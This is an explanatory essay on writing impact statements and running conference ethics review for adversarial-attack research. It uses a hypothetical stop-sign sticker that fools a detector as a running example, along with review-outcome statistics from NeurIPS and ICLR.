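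The statement could also have described the misuse uplift, using the paper's own results. The best earlier attack tested already fooled the classifiers on at least 98.8% of images. The new attack fooled them on at least 99.3%, with 35% to 58% fewer queries. It therefore makes an attacker faster and less likely to be noticed, but hardly more able to fool the classifiers.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found other researchers making the same argument, that their work only improved on what already existed. It is a good argument when they show how large the improvement is, but they should not stretch it to "no impact".

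The appendix also cites the 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues at UC Irvine to support the claim that attacks help to make vehicles safer. That study contains some of the best evidence that an attack that succeeds against a detector may not succeed against the whole car. Wang, Zuo and colleagues do not mention this finding, although it would have supported a more cautious statement about harm.

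Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues are more open about misuse. They acknowledge that someone could use their attack to evade security-sensitive classifiers or to manipulate systems in "safety-critical applications". They do not say which applications they mean or how a generated picture would get into one.

As a precaution, they released their code and data "strictly for research purposes", under licences that encourage responsible use. Such a licence may influence a company or a university, which has a reputation to protect and lawyers to advise it, but it will not deter someone willing to tamper with a stop sign. A safeguard has to impose an actual restriction, as the release plan for the sticker does.

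### Defences without a test

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues also list adversarial training, the detection of AI-generated content and combinations of defences as ways to reduce the risk. Listing defences that already exist is better than hoping that someone will invent one. However, the paper's own results for adversarially trained classifiers give the list little support.

The team made 780 pictures to fool an undefended classifier, and 97.82% of them succeeded. It then tested the pictures on other classifiers, counting a success if the attacker's chosen label was among the top five answers. With the stronger version of the attack, 37 pictures fooled the standard Inception V3 classifier and 29 fooled its adversarially trained version. EfficientNet B7 showed the opposite pattern, with 31 pictures fooling the standard version and 50 fooling the adversarially trained one.

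That version comes from research on using adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition, so the result does not show that adversarial training is useless as a defence. But the images in this comparison were all made to fool a different, undefended classifier, and an attacker who targeted the defended classifiers directly would probably do better.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, show how much more readers can learn from a test. They tampered with the training data for simulated driving programs so that a particular manoeuvre by nearby cars would trigger a dangerous action. The attack does not involve an image classifier. They then tried two existing defences against it.

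Smoothing the vehicles' recorded paths before training cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the triggered action was sudden braking, but the rate stayed at 100% when the action was a sudden left turn. The other defence, which limits the influence of unusual training examples, left the rate at 100% for both actions. Chen and colleagues concluded that the existing defences were insufficient. This result is more useful to a developer than a list of untested defences because it identifies a partial remedy and the case in which it fails.

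### Rewriting the sticker's statement

A team in a hurry might write this about the sticker:

> Attackers could misuse our method to cause accidents involving autonomous vehicles. We release our code for research only and hope the community will use it to build more robust detectors.

This statement would suit almost any attack paper on driving, and nobody could check it. Still, it does not clearly fall short of the standards of 2020. Nanayakkara and colleagues would probably have counted it as discussing robustness, naming an affected field and saying who should act.

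With the results of the assessment, the team could write this instead:

> Our sticker hides a stop sign from an open-source detector at 70% of detection moments. We tested only the detector, not a car. A vandal could use the sticker to film automated cars running a stop sign that people can still see. This would endanger pedestrians at the crossing, especially children, whom detectors miss more often. We did not test whether cars that miss the sign still avoid pedestrians. For copies on 25 signs over 30 days, we estimate 0.02 collisions if such cars miss one person in a thousand and 1.7 if they miss one in ten. Both estimates assume that one vehicle in fifty uses this detector and needs only one detection to stop. If the cars use trackers that need four detections in a row, the estimates rise to 0.6 and 58 collisions. Of adults hit at 25 mph, about a third would suffer serious injuries and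 3% to 13% would die. Retraining the detector cut the sticker's success rate to 10%, but a redesigned sticker reached 55%. Cars that slow down at mapped crossings would reduce the danger from both stickers. We informed the detector's maintainers, carmakers and the road-safety regulator three months before publication. We are releasing the retrained detector and our test code but restricting access to the sticker and its design code. The appendix gives our calculations.

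This version has about 210 words, only some 40 more than the average statement in 2020.

**The attacker and the victims.** The revised statement replaces "attackers" with a vandal who has a motive, and "accidents" with danger to pedestrians at a crossing. The words "that people can still see" explain why the vandal would want the sticker when putting a bag over the sign is easier. Readers who think that nobody would bother, or that a different attacker matters more, can now dispute a specific claim. The statement doesn't describe how to make the sticker, so the added detail does not help the vandal much.

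The short version contains no figures. The full version explains what the 70% success rate is a percentage of and states that no car was involved, so that readers don't mistake it for the share of cars that run the sign.

The team gives the likelihood in figures because "could" is true of almost anything and "unlikely" would mean different things to different readers. It puts the low and high estimates in the same sentence so that nobody can easily quote one without the other, and it names the untested step that accounts for the difference. The team should state in the appendix that the figure of 58 is not a forecast and that the estimates assume ten independent detection moments.

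Some authors will reasonably worry that rough numbers look more certain than they are. This is why the statement includes the guess about one vehicle in fifty. A carmaker that knows the real share can quickly correct the estimate.

A collision's severity could range from a bruise to a death, so the team also states the risk of each serious outcome at the street's speed limit. The team writes "adults" because the newest injury data exclude children.

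The part on defence now gives a test result and a recommendation instead of the hope that "the community" will build better detectors. The team reports both the 55% and the 10% so that nobody mistakes retraining for a full remedy. It advises carmakers to make cars slow down at mapped crossings, but does not count this as protection that already exists.

In the passage on the release, the team has replaced "For research purposes only" with a report of whom it told, when it told them and what it is withholding. These are actions the team has taken, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of them.

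Writing the extra words takes perhaps an hour, but gathering the facts behind them takes much longer. To get the 55% figure, the team had to design a second sticker, and they had to begin disclosure three months before publication. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors in 2020 probably wrote their statements near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule late. The sticker's developers would do better to draft theirs before the main experiments and leave blanks for the numbers. They would then see the blank after "a redesigned sticker reached" and remember to run that test while they still had time.

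## Reviewing the statement, and whether review changes the research

After the sticker's developers submit their paper, the technical reviewers also decide whether its dangers get closer scrutiny. A reviewer who has an ethical concern about a paper can formally give it an ethics flag, which may bring in an expert. Flags have become common, but they seldom stop a paper from being published. The best evidence so far suggests that they change the wording of papers more often than the research.

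### From a flag to a decision

At NeurIPS, a paper can be flagged for ethics review by its reviewers or by an area chair, who manages the reviews for a group of papers. The 2026 review form lists eight kinds of major concern, and the sticker would fit under "safety and security". NeurIPS wants reviewers to flag a paper when they need an expert's opinion and to deal with clear problems themselves. One of its examples of a clear problem is a paper that doesn't discuss dual use, meaning the harmful uses of a method that also has good ones. Reviewers can ask for a revision or recommend rejection, so a sticker paper that never mentions misuse could be rejected before an ethics reviewer reads it.

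Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each, comment on the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The authors can reply, and the area chair weighs the comments along with the other reviews. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the process is not meant to punish anyone. Rejections for gross violations are rare, and in those cases the conference has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

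*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest figures for one year. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers to examine them, normally two to a paper. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Ethics review therefore visibly affected the decision on nine of the flagged papers, about 3%.

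In 2023, five ICLR chairs screened 190 flagged papers before any expert saw them. They handled policy matters such as plagiarism themselves and sent the harder ethical questions to an Ethics Committee, which examined at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally and rejected none on ethical grounds alone. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. This saved effort, but researchers who submitted a weak paper might get no expert advice before taking the same attack to another conference. NeurIPS had assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper in 2021 to avoid this.

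*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of flagged ICLR submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Because these are counts rather than shares of all submissions, they do not show that reviewers' concern grew tenfold. NeurIPS (2023) reported that its number of flagged submissions rose from 474 to 502 in a year, while their share of all submissions fell from 4.37% to 3.77%.

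### How far reviewers agree

Whether a committee flags a paper is only weak evidence of whether the paper is dangerous. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. One flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and an overlap of three or more would have occurred only about 2% of the time. The overlap was therefore probably not due to chance, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Technical judgements vary a lot too. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of these papers.

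The experts also disagreed. Figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that the ethics reviewers split on about 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that both found no issue in about 35%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented.

At NeurIPS 2022, the chairs had to read 115 flagged papers by hand because the reviewers had not chosen a category of concern. The chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them, as Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. They also searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find papers that reviewers had missed. Those terms might turn up a paper on a shirt that hides its wearer from police cameras, but they would probably miss one on stickers that make a classifier misread a stop sign.

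### Who takes responsibility

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) looked at what authors and ethics reviewers ask of each other. They read 231 impact statements and all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. The reviews covered 50 papers. Statements were no longer compulsory that year, and about a third of papers had one.

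Authors often wrote as if they had no control over the harm. In 14% of the statements they attributed it to malicious users, and in 18% to use outside the intended conditions. Some left the problem to whoever applied the method, usually with a vague call for caution. Others left it to future researchers or pointed out that every paper in their subfield had the same problem. Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2.2% (five statements) reported having carried one out. The sticker's developers could reasonably put some of the blame on a vandal, but they decide whether to publish a printable design.

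The ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text. They asked for additions in two-thirds of the 96 reviews and for removals in only six, in one case of an example attack. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 51% of reviews, and doing something to reduce it in 27.1%. Some also excused a paper because its whole subfield had the same problem. That reasoning would excuse every paper on attacking sign detectors from addressing the danger to road users.

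Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions each time. That is encouraging, but nearly all of these papers were accepted, and the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. The conference checked whether authors had kept their promises, but only when acceptance depended on it.

### What happened to 446 flagged papers

Nishi and colleagues studied what authors do after a rejection, when the original reviewers can no longer influence them. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had a flag, and 1,857 of those had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched a large index of publications for later versions, checked the most likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. For each match, they compared the concern in the original review with the relevant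 parts of the submitted and later versions.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly changed wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Changed procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly changed procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly changed methods, such as data or tests | 5 | 1.1% |

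In 83% of papers, the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 76, they made changes such as adding safety tests, obtaining ethics-board approval, removing details that identified people, or restricting access to data.

To find out why, the team read the full review histories of 25 cases and invited the authors to interviews. In these histories, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of those concessions were missing from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

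Three of the 25 invited authors agreed to talk. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers" and had mainly added tables and metrics. Another called review "an editorial process", although this team had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods almost untouched and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers, but their accounts fit the pattern in the documents.

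The 83% probably makes flags look less effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who dropped a project because of a flag is missing from the study. They traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. They also left out about 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, the group in which a conference has the most power to insist on changes.

Some flags were presumably mistaken, too, and it is reasonable to ignore those. If ICLR's flags were like those at NeurIPS in 2021, both experts would have found no issue in about 35% of the 446 papers. That would leave about 290, of which at most 26% had changed methods or procedures, which is still low.

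Other weaknesses in the study could have made flags look more effective than they were. Authors may have changed a method for reasons unrelated to the flag, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Four researchers sorted the papers and met to align their judgements, but they don't report how often they agreed.

### A formality or a useful record

Statements and flags could become a formality. Soon after NeurIPS introduced its rule, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) warned in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that researchers might treat ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project, or come to believe that a few paragraphs can settle a hard question. They also warned that authors who understate the risks could create a false sense of security.

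But they saw possible benefits that do not require a change of method. Researchers who have to think about harm may choose their next project differently. Regulators and companies can also learn of a risk early from a written statement, and a collection of statements can show where researchers disagree about a risk. The study of resubmissions followed single projects, so it could not have detected most of these effects, and there is little direct evidence that they occur.

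The case for a public record is stronger for an attack on road signs than for most research, because a carmaker can act on the paper. If a reviewer persuades the sticker's developers to write that they tested no car, Nishi and colleagues would count this as changed wording, since the experiment stays the same. But the added sentence could help a carmaker judge the 70% figure more accurately. If the developers instead wrote that retraining solves the problem, the record would do harm.

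The conference also affects what reaches the public. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if an accepted paper's authors choose to. A carmaker might therefore read the team's estimate without learning that an expert had disputed it. Prunkl and colleagues describe a more open approach at a 2015 networking conference, where the organisers published a paper with a statement of their concerns at the top. The study had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their consent.

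On balance, the view that review is a formality is mostly right about methods, at least for rejected papers. The record can still be worth having if the statement is specific enough for someone to use or correct.

### Proposals for change

By the time researchers submit a paper to a conference, they have finished most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission earlier. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach that Stanford University tried with research grants. Applicants to one AI funding programme had to describe their project's risks to society and their plans to reduce them, and they received the money only after completing a review by a multidisciplinary panel. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design,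 and all were willing to go through it again.

These are the researchers' own accounts, from one university, and nobody checked them against the finished work. Early review must also consider dangers that nobody has measured yet. The sticker's developers could have planned a mannequin test at that stage, but they could not have known the 70% figure. Asking early also does not guarantee a useful answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British grant competition in which nanoscience researchers had to list their project's risks. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, none discussed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt unqualified for the task.

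A conference or a university panel would also miss much of the work that companies do before they submit anything. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 industry researchers and found that a culture of speed and a lack of support discouraged them from considering harm. They worked with these researchers to design an assessment template that a company could adopt without waiting for a conference to act.

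Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially report any earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the concern without showing the new reviewers the earlier review. This would stop authors from escaping a valid objection by changing conferences.

The obvious objection is that flags are inconsistent, so a careless one could stay with a paper for years. Honest authors would also be at a disadvantage to those who kept quiet. Conferences could reduce the problem by carrying over only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, though many flagged papers never reach an ethics reviewer.

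**Better-matched experts.** NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers in 2021. Of these, 92 had expertise in discrimination and fairness and 34 in privacy and security, but reviewers flagged more papers for privacy and security (51) than for discrimination and fairness (34). None of the seven categories covered physical injury. A paper on the sticker needs a reviewer who knows how a car uses a detector's output. Such people are scarce at a machine-learning conference, and recruiting them takes time. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 experts to help, and only 128 agreed.

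Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, recommend a separate ethics committee because ordinary reviewers may lack the knowledge or the time. They also want conferences to publish the number of ethics reviews and their general outcomes. They acknowledge that an extra stage adds work and could delay decisions, and that someone might flag a paper for improper reasons. Careless and hostile flags are easier to spot when every flag requires an explanation, as it does under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* for language research.

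Publishing the ethics reviews would help other authors learn from them, but Luccioni and colleagues worry about unhelpful public interference. Publishing the review of an attack paper could also publicise a weakness before carmakers have fixed it.

### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers don't have to wait for any of these reforms to ask better questions. The guidance in NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) is to check whether the flagged concern is valid, whether there are others and whether the authors have done enough about them. Authors need not remove the risk completely. For an attack on sign, vehicle or pedestrian recognition, that could mean asking:

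| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would use this attack, and whom could a car hit? | A person with a reason to prefer it to covering the sign, and the road users at a described place | "Malicious actors could cause accidents" |
| What is the success rate a percentage of? | Images, approaches or drives, with the miss rate for an unaltered sign or person | "The attack fools self-driving cars 70% of the time" |
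| How would the error affect the car's movement? | A test of the whole vehicle, or a calculation that states how the tracker works and when the car must brake | A missed sign "obviously" leads to a crash |
| How likely and how severe is an injury? | A range, and the assumption that changes it most | "Unlikely", or one precise figure with no assumptions |
| Does the defence survive an attack redesigned to beat it? | The result of that test, or an admission that nobody has run it | A high score against the original attack |
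| Whom did the authors tell, and what are they withholding? | Recipients, dates and a reason for each decision | "For research purposes only" |
| Could the tests have hurt anyone? | The site, the speeds and who could stop the car | "We took all necessary precautions" |

A poor answer doesn't always justify a flag. If the only problem is a badly described success rate, asking for a clearer sentence is enough. A reviewer who can't judge whether a printable pattern is safe to release should ask for an expert.

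Failing to warn the makers of a vulnerable system is more serious, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the common problems in 2021. Cranor and colleagues quote the 2025 rules of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, which recommend giving 45 to 90 days' notice before publication. The rules allow longer in exceptional cases, such as when a company shows that it needs more time to install a fix. The sticker team's release plan fits these rules.

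Reviewers can also ask for an experiment, if it is small enough to run while authors are answering reviews. At NeurIPS, authors cannot upload a revised paper then, but they can report new results. The 29 mannequin runs would be small enough if the sticker's developers already had a car and a closed site.
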